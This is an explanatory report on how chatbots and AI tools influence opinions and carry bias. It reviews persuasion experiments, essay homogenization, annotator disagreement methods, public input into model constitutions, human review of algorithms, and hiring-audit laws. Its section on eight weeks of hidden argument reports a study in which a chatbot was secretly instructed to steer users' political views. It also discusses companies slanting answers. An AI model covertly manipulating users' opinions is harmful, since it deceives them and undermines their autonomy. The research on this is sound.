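In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

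Most of the change in opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

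The people in these experiments had agreed to discuss a subject the researchers chose. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to reach people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers separately whether people receive a message and whether they accept it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both steps with their own chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.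 The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of those two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
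| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect was small partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent of the covert group still never encountered the argument. The chatbot would have had even fewer chances with other subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations, immigration in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent.

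The argument also had little effect on people who did receive it. Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved their opinions by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings for the subject later received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. The sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

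Timing probably exaggerates the tenfold difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some covert messages were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert group's shift was 0.099 standard deviations. This is only suggestive, because people who discuss such subjects just before a survey may differ from the rest. But fresh effects were also much larger than old ones in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

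The slant of the writing assistants was also hidden, but they had a much larger effect, probably because their users had to spend several minutes thinking about the subject. In a side experiment that supports this, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly presented social media more favorably to some of them. Those people's opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A student who writes an essay about the death penalty with a slanted assistant is therefore probably influenced more than someone who asks a slanted chatbot for recipes and travel tips.

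### What one point would mean among 100 million users

Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users moves a net 1 percent of them, or 1 million people, from opposing a proposal to supporting it. If all the users vote, the margin changes by 2 million votes, because one side loses a million and the other gains a million. A proposal that would have lost by 50.4 to 49.6 percent among these users would win by 50.6 to 49.4.

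Velez and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that this would happen. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain, because its confidence interval corresponds to anything from 1.6 million people moving the wrong way to 3.7 million moving the intended way. The small shift on the five-point scale is a little more certain, but it doesn't show how many people changed sides. An average shift of 0.05 could mean that one person in twenty moved from "strongly oppose" to "oppose", which would not change any votes.

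The researchers also had the chatbot argue against each person's existing view, so it pushed supporters one way and opponents the other. A company that did the same to 100 million people would lose supporters as well as gain them. To change the total, it would have to push everyone the same way, and it can't convert people who already agree. If half of the 100 million already supported the proposal, persuading 1 percent of the rest would add 500,000 supporters instead of a million.

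The conditions also differed from ordinary use. Participants earned money for having at least ten conversations a week, and the researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a more polarised subject or in a prominent election. But a company could go further than the researchers did, by training a model to be persuasive instead of only changing its instructions, or by slanting its answers on many subjects at once. It could also continue for years, although the weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks.

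Open persuasion could produce the same average shift by changing far fewer people's views. If 5 percent of users had a conversation that moved their opinion by 21 points, the average shift across all users would initially be about 1 point. Anthropic estimates that about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. The share of users who discuss these topics at some point is probably higher, since each person has many conversations. But people who raise politics tend to be the most politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

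### Essays that become more alike

A writing assistant can change how people describe their own lives even when its suggestions contain no argument. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to draft an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of them got suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

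The suggestions often suited an American writer better. When Indians began to write about food, the first suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and for festivals it was always Christmas. Most people ignored these. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose Christmas, as did 5 of the 36 who had them, almost the same share.

How people wrote changed more than which subjects they chose. An Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one who had suggestions wrote about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth", which could describe festivals in many countries.

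To measure the change, Agarwal and colleagues had a language model convert each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then compared the lists. The highest possible similarity score is 1. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same subject was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The suggestions also made essays more alike within each country, including the United States.

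Each group's writing moved closer to the other's unaided writing, by 0.22 standard deviations for Indians and 0.12 for Americans. Grammar corrections don't seem to explain the difference, because they were about as common in both groups. The result fits the Western lean that other researchers have found in chatbots' values.

The differences between the countries did not disappear. A simple classifier could tell which country an essay came from 90.6 percent of the time when it was written without suggestions and 83.5 percent when it was written with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. That is only slightly better than always guessing "India", which would have been right for 55 percent of the emails written with suggestions.

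These figures are less certain than they look. The similarity scores come from nearly 7,000 pairs of essays, but only 118 people wrote the essays, and each essay appears in many pairs. Suggestions supplied about half of the text in the Indians' essays and 42 percent in the Americans', but the participants were paid by the task, which gave them a reason to accept text they might have rejected in a real email.

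In return, Indians finished 35 percent faster with suggestions and Americans 30 percent faster. Many people would accept a blander leave request to save that time, but the loss matters more in a story or an account of a festival. An assistant's habits can also reach people who never use it, because they read what its users write.

### Rival chatbots, wary users and corrected beliefs

Competition limits any one company's influence. OpenAI reached a billion users later than it had expected, partly because of rivals, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. If two chatbots with equal audiences lean in opposite directions, as GPT and Grok did when forced to choose midterm candidates, their effects on average opinion nationwide could partly cancel out, though each user might still hear mainly one side. Competition can't cancel a lean that most of the models share,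 such as their secular lean.

Users may also leave a chatbot that seems to be pushing an opinion. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the covert group rated the chatbot 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale than people who used the ordinary chatbot, and were 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and used it about as often during the study, when they were being paid. A company might accept effects this small. People who already agree with a slant may not object at all, since in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment they were the least likely to notice it.

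Chatbots' ability to change minds can also do good. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. That effect is larger than the one their own open conversation had on opinions about basic income. A chatbot that supplies many relevant facts can leave someone better informed, especially if they would otherwise have read a misleading campaign leaflet.

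In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, so they would have had trouble telling which kind of model they were talking to. They therefore depended mainly on the companies that built and deployed the model to protect them from false claims.

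## Methods and laws meant to reduce the bias

People can act against bias at every stage, from the first labels to a lawsuit years later. *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches* (Hashky and Ragan, 2026) examined 100 conference papers that proposed ways to reduce bias in AI, and concluded that people are involved in every method. Each method therefore requires someone to make new choices, such as which raters to hire or which gap between groups to call unfair.

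When a system predicts the wrong thing, the most direct remedy is to change what it is trained to predict, as researchers did with the health care algorithm. That works if people agree on what the system should predict. Raters disagree about what is offensive or helpful, so their ratings need other remedies.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

A developer can hire raters from more countries and backgrounds, as PRISM and Community Alignment did. This costs more, and a majority vote can still remove the new raters' views, so the developer also needs a way to preserve disagreement among raters.

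One way to preserve disagreement among raters is to train the model on *soft labels*. If two of three raters call a comment sexist, the training target is two-thirds instead of "sexist". Another way is to train the model to predict each rater's answer separately, which also preserves who disagreed.

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) compared both methods with majority labels. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist. Models trained on majority labels did worse on comments where the raters disagreed, misclassifying 30 to 45 percent of them, compared with 9 to 23 percent of the comments on which all three raters agreed.

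Neither alternative clearly changed how often the models matched the majority. Soft labels brought the models' estimates closer to the raters' split on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further from the raters on unanimous comments in six of the eight. This happens when a model becomes less confident about everything. Suppose a model gives a 90 percent probability of sexism to two comments, one that all three raters called sexist and one that only two did. Lowering both estimates to 75 percent cuts the error on the contested comment from 23 points to 8, but raises the error on the unanimous one from 10 to 25.

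None of the models could reliably predict which comments people would disagree about, so a platform can't yet depend on such a model to send only the contested comments to human moderators.

Soft labels helped more in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns political arguments that leave a step unstated. The model trained on soft labels found 70.6 percent of the most disputed kind, compared with 60.8 percent for the model trained on majority-vote labels. Majority voting tended to label these cases as containing no such argument. The two models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

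Even if a platform knew that exactly 40 percent of people find a comment offensive, someone would still have to decide how much each person's opinion should count in choosing whether to delete it.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a system's operator choose openly whose judgments the system follows. Its model learns to predict how each individual rater would judge a new comment. The operator specifies a jury of 12, for example six women and six men with a certain mix of races and political views. The system draws raters who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same make-up and uses the median result, so that one unusual draw doesn't decide the outcome.

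Changing the makeup of a jury can reverse a decision even if every rater's opinion stays the same. Suppose 40 percent of a site's raters think a comment is toxic and the rest think it should stay up. The comment mocks a group that supplies a fifth of the raters, and 80 percent of them call it toxic, compared with 30 percent of everyone else. A 12-person jury that mirrors the site has about two members from the mocked group and ten others. On average, 4.6 of the 12 would call the comment toxic, so it usually stays up. If the operator gives the mocked group six seats, the average rises to 6.6, and the comment comes down more often than not.

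Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury of their choice, and analysed 16 of the answers. Compared with the raters in the original data, who were 74 percent white, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. These juries reached a different verdict from a standard classifier on 13.6 percent of comments, mostly the more divisive ones.

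The method also predicted the selected jurors' own ratings better than the standard classifier did. Its average error was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier, on a scale where 1 means "slightly toxic". The standard classifier was much less accurate for Black raters than for Asian raters, and the new method nearly closed that gap.

These benefits require detailed data about raters, including private facts such as their sexual orientation, which could leak. Small groups are hard to represent. The dataset had more than 11,000 raters in its largest group but only 54 conservative Hispanic men. Demographic categories may also predict opinions poorly. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an earlier study in which telling a model about raters' demographics did not improve its predictions.

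The operator can also misuse the power to choose the jury. Gordon and colleagues warn that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and that a platform could blame its jury for decisions that are its own responsibility. They suggest publishing the jury's make-up so that the people affected can challenge it, as lawyers in US courts can challenge the removal of jurors.

Publication allows criticism but doesn't give the operator a right to choose. Coyne argues that raters gain authority over a system only if they both represent the population and have the company's agreement to be bound by their decisions. By that standard, a jury chosen by one moderator gives the moderator useful evidence about opinion, but no mandate. Coyne also notes that people who lose a majority vote have more reason to accept the result if they can expect to win on other questions. A dialect group that loses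 every vote on its own speech doesn't have that reason.

### Public input into a chatbot's principles

Some companies have asked members of the public to help write the principles that govern a chatbot. The best-tested example uses constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible answers using written instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A developer can therefore change the instructions without hiring people to rate every answer again.

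For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, sex, income and region. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own statements. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and irrelevant or offensive statements, 275 remained.

The researchers selected statements by their support in two groups of participants, rather than by total votes. Software grouped people who tended to vote alike, then multiplied each statement's approval rates in the two groups. If one group is twice as large as the other, a statement supported by 90 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller one has 77 percent support overall, but scores only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A statement with 86 percent support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723,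 so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

This protects a minority only if the software recognises it as a group, so a religious community scattered across both groups would have no veto. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) therefore describes the process as still a kind of majority rule.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two sets shared about half of their ideas, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The public's model showed less stereotyping on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. Human raters comparing the two models for harmlessness slightly favoured Anthropic's, which would win about 53 percent of the time.

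Public input did not make the model's politics more representative. Its answers matched the opinions of every US political group less closely than the company's model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. People who want an impartial chatbot may therefore get one that reflects their own opinions less.

The researchers still made many choices. They wrote the 21 opening statements, excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and set the number of ideas to match Anthropic's constitution. They also left it to the model to resolve conflicts between principles, often the hardest part of a dispute about values.

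OpenAI tried a different method in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. A model then ranked the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals for changing the Spec, rejected or postponed others, and did not ask the participants whether the final wording reflected their views.

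In both projects the company decided what to do with the answers. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that a company can write thoughtful principles and still lack the authority to set them for everyone. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries with publicly mandated models draft, test and revise their own constitutions with public participation. An elected government would have a better claim to that authority than a company, but a state can also use it to suppress criticism of itself, as China's rules on chatbots show.

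### Showing reviewers that a system may be biased

Later in the process, an organisation can try to help its human reviewers catch bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chart of an AI's ethnic bias would make parole decisions fairer. The 48 participants were Americans with no legal training, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

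The participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates described by a photograph, personal details and a criminal record. The researchers had given candidates of each race and sex the same real records from Florida, so no group had worse records than another, and half of the candidates in each group had reoffended. Every participant made decisions without AI help, with an AI's recommendations, and with the recommendations plus the chart, in varying order. The chart showed how strongly the AI supposedly favoured one race and which inputs contributed.

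The recommendations and the charts were simulated. The AI was right exactly half the time, and a random number generator produced the bias figures. This let the researchers study people's reactions separately from the quality of a real tool, but neither the advice nor the charts could help anyone judge a candidate.

For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap between accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates, regardless of which was higher. The table gives the average gaps, along with the gap expected by luck for an unbiased person with a 60 percent chance of getting each decision right.

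| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Racial gap in accuracy (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from luck alone (points) | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But participants made four times as many decisions with the chart as alone, and luck produces smaller gaps over more decisions, just as a coin tossed 32 times usually lands closer to half heads than one tossed eight times. The researchers say they ruled out this problem with a simulation before the study. Even so, the gaps measured in all three conditions are no larger than luck would produce, so the experiment is weak evidence that the chart reduced bias.

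Another result favours the chart. When participants denied parole, they were right 62.8 percent of the time with the chart and 45.3 percent alone. The lower figure is puzzling because half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who judges 60 percent of all candidates correctly must be right in more than half of their denials. Participants who denied parole to very few candidates may partly explain it. Participants also agreed with the AI about as often with the chart (57 percent) as without it (59 percent). Repeating the study with equal numbers of decisions and a tool whose bias is real would be a much better test.

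Reminding people of their own bias may be more effective. In the American CV-screening experiment, people who first took an implicit bias test were 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes.

### Testing a system or reviewing single cases

Many policies rely on staff to catch a system's mistakes case by case. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that these policies rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He says such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", a passage quoted in Wilson and colleagues' paper on humanwashing. An agency can buy a poor tool on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when the tool fails.

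Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned form of review works, and present that evidence to the public, rather than simply remove the reviewer. This moves the burden of proof from the person harmed to the agency.

Wilson and colleagues compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies make products sound better for the environment than they are. The phrase comes from control engineering, where sensors send information to an operator and the operator's commands go back to the machine. A caseworker who receives a score has no such control over the software and is "in the loop" only in the everyday sense of being kept informed. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what the evidence for it is. If there is no evident effect, they call the claim that a human is in the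 loop "humanwashing".

Testing before release can find errors that case review misses. Suppose a fraud tool wrongly flags 12 percent of innocent people in one group and 6 percent in another. A tester who runs it on 1,000 innocent people from each group will find about 120 and 60 false alarms, a difference far too large to be chance. A caseworker who opens ten files a week sees only people who look suspicious, one at a time. Testing Robodebt on a few hundred people with payslips would have exposed the averaging error before the government sent any demands.

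Testing works only if the tester knows the right answers, and the people who later use the system may differ from those in the test, as Amsterdam found when its welfare model's bias reversed in the pilot. Tests also can't cover every unusual circumstance. If a system wrongly calculates that someone owes money because their employer reported the wrong wage, they need a person who can look at the payslip and cancel the debt.

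Defenders of human review can therefore accept Green's evidence and still want to keep human review. It gives people someone to hear their side, a decision they can appeal, and an official who must give reasons. These are valuable even if reviewers are no more accurate than the machine on average. But they don't justify using a tool that would fail a basic test, and they help only if the reviewer can change the result. Successful appeals protect other people only if they lead someone to re-examine the rule, which didn't happen for years with Robodebt.

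### Auditing systems that many employers share

An audit of a shared system should report results for each position as well as pooled figures, because in the pymetrics data an acceptable average hid large gaps at particular employers. Results for a single position are harder to interpret because they cover fewer applicants. If two groups' selection rates are 60 and 42 percent, the gap is unlikely to be luck with 100 applicants in each group, but with 50 in each, luck would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in fourteen.

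Testing many positions also creates false alarms. At the usual 5 percent standard, an auditor who tests 772 fair positions would expect about 39 to look unfair. A vendor can deal with this by using a stricter standard, combining several years of data for one position, and retesting the flagged positions on new applicants.

Auditing each employer separately can't show whether the same people are being rejected everywhere. To find that out, an auditor has to link applications across employers, as the pymetrics researchers did for one vendor's customers. To learn whether switching vendors helps, a regulator would need records from several vendors, with safeguards for applicants' privacy.

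In *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that equal opportunity requires more than one way to succeed. They use the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a *bottleneck*, a narrow point that people must pass to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if failing it rules people out instead of putting them at a minor disadvantage. On this view, even an accurate hiring test can be a problem if every employer requires it. Employers could make the bottleneck less severe by also accepting a work sample or a trial shift from people who fail the test, though they would have to pay for the extra assessments.

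A cheaper remedy is a lottery near the cut-off. Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson proposed in 2024 that organisations use some randomness when they allocate scarce opportunities with machine learning. Suppose 20 firms share one ranking of 100 applicants and all interview the same top 25. If each firm instead interviews the top 20 and draws its last five names at random from those ranked 21 to 40, each person in that range has a one in four chance of an interview at each firm, and a 99.7 percent chance (1 − 0.75²⁰) of at least one interview. About 40 people then get interviews instead of 25, while the total number of interviews stays the same.

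The lottery cuts interviews for the people ranked 21 to 25 from 20 each to about five. If the ranking is accurate, the firms also interview slightly weaker candidates. But a screening score can rarely separate the 25th applicant from the 26th reliably, so that loss should be small near the cut-off. The lottery also produces evidence about people the firms would otherwise never meet. It would not create more jobs, and if the ranking puts a whole group near the bottom, a lottery in the middle won't help them.

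### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, lenders and benefit agencies use. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

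Article 14 covers several of the conditions under which reviewers do better, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A provider could try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning and some training. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory tool as often as a fair one despite a warning. The Act goes further for systems that identify people at a distance by face or other biometric data. It generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

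Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay it, as the Commission had proposed in November 2025. It will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Europeans have to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law.

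Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to face solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

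In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits fully automated decisions, by adding a token reviewer. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to give someone a loan. A court could therefore reasonably treat reviewers who nearly always copy a tool differently from those who often overrule it.

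### New York City's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing a law on hiring software, Local Law 144, in July 2023. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants in advance that it will use the tool. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

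The city's rules allow an audit to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This gives the auditor a larger sample, but the pooled figures can hide a gap at one employer. The audit also measures only gaps between groups, so it would not detect a tool that scores everyone badly or rejects the same people at every firm.

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The employers without published audits may not have broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, an employer falls outside the law if it gives the score no more weight than any other factor and doesn't use it to overrule a person's conclusion. Employers decide for themselves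 whether they meet these conditions, and outsiders can't easily check.

Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool nobody has told them about, so a regulator that waits for complaints will miss most violations.

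### Colorado and the federal government

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to assess their systems' effects. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, drops the general duty of care and the required assessments. It mainly requires that people be told when a system helps make an important decision about them, get an explanation of unfavourable results, and be able to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

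Colorado has moved from checking whole systems towards reviewing single cases. The change reduces costs for companies, and a person rejected because of a wrong record will have a clearer way to fix it. But if a tool scores someone lower because of a pattern across thousands of applicants, that person may find no wrong fact to correct, and the reviewer may not see the pattern.

Federal policy has moved away from enforcement based on unequal effects. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, more than a year before the Justice Department's opinion against the 1978 guidelines. In December 2025 he ordered the department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In the same order he criticised Colorado's original law, saying it might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects.

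An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess and monitor its effects, train the staff who oversee it, and give people a way to appeal, though agencies can waive these requirements in some circumstances. Private employers have no equivalent federal duty to test. They can still be liable for unequal effects in employment, because Congress wrote that liability into a statute in 1991 and a president can't repeal a statute by order. Applicants can sue, as those in the Workday case have done, but they have to obtain the evidence themselves.
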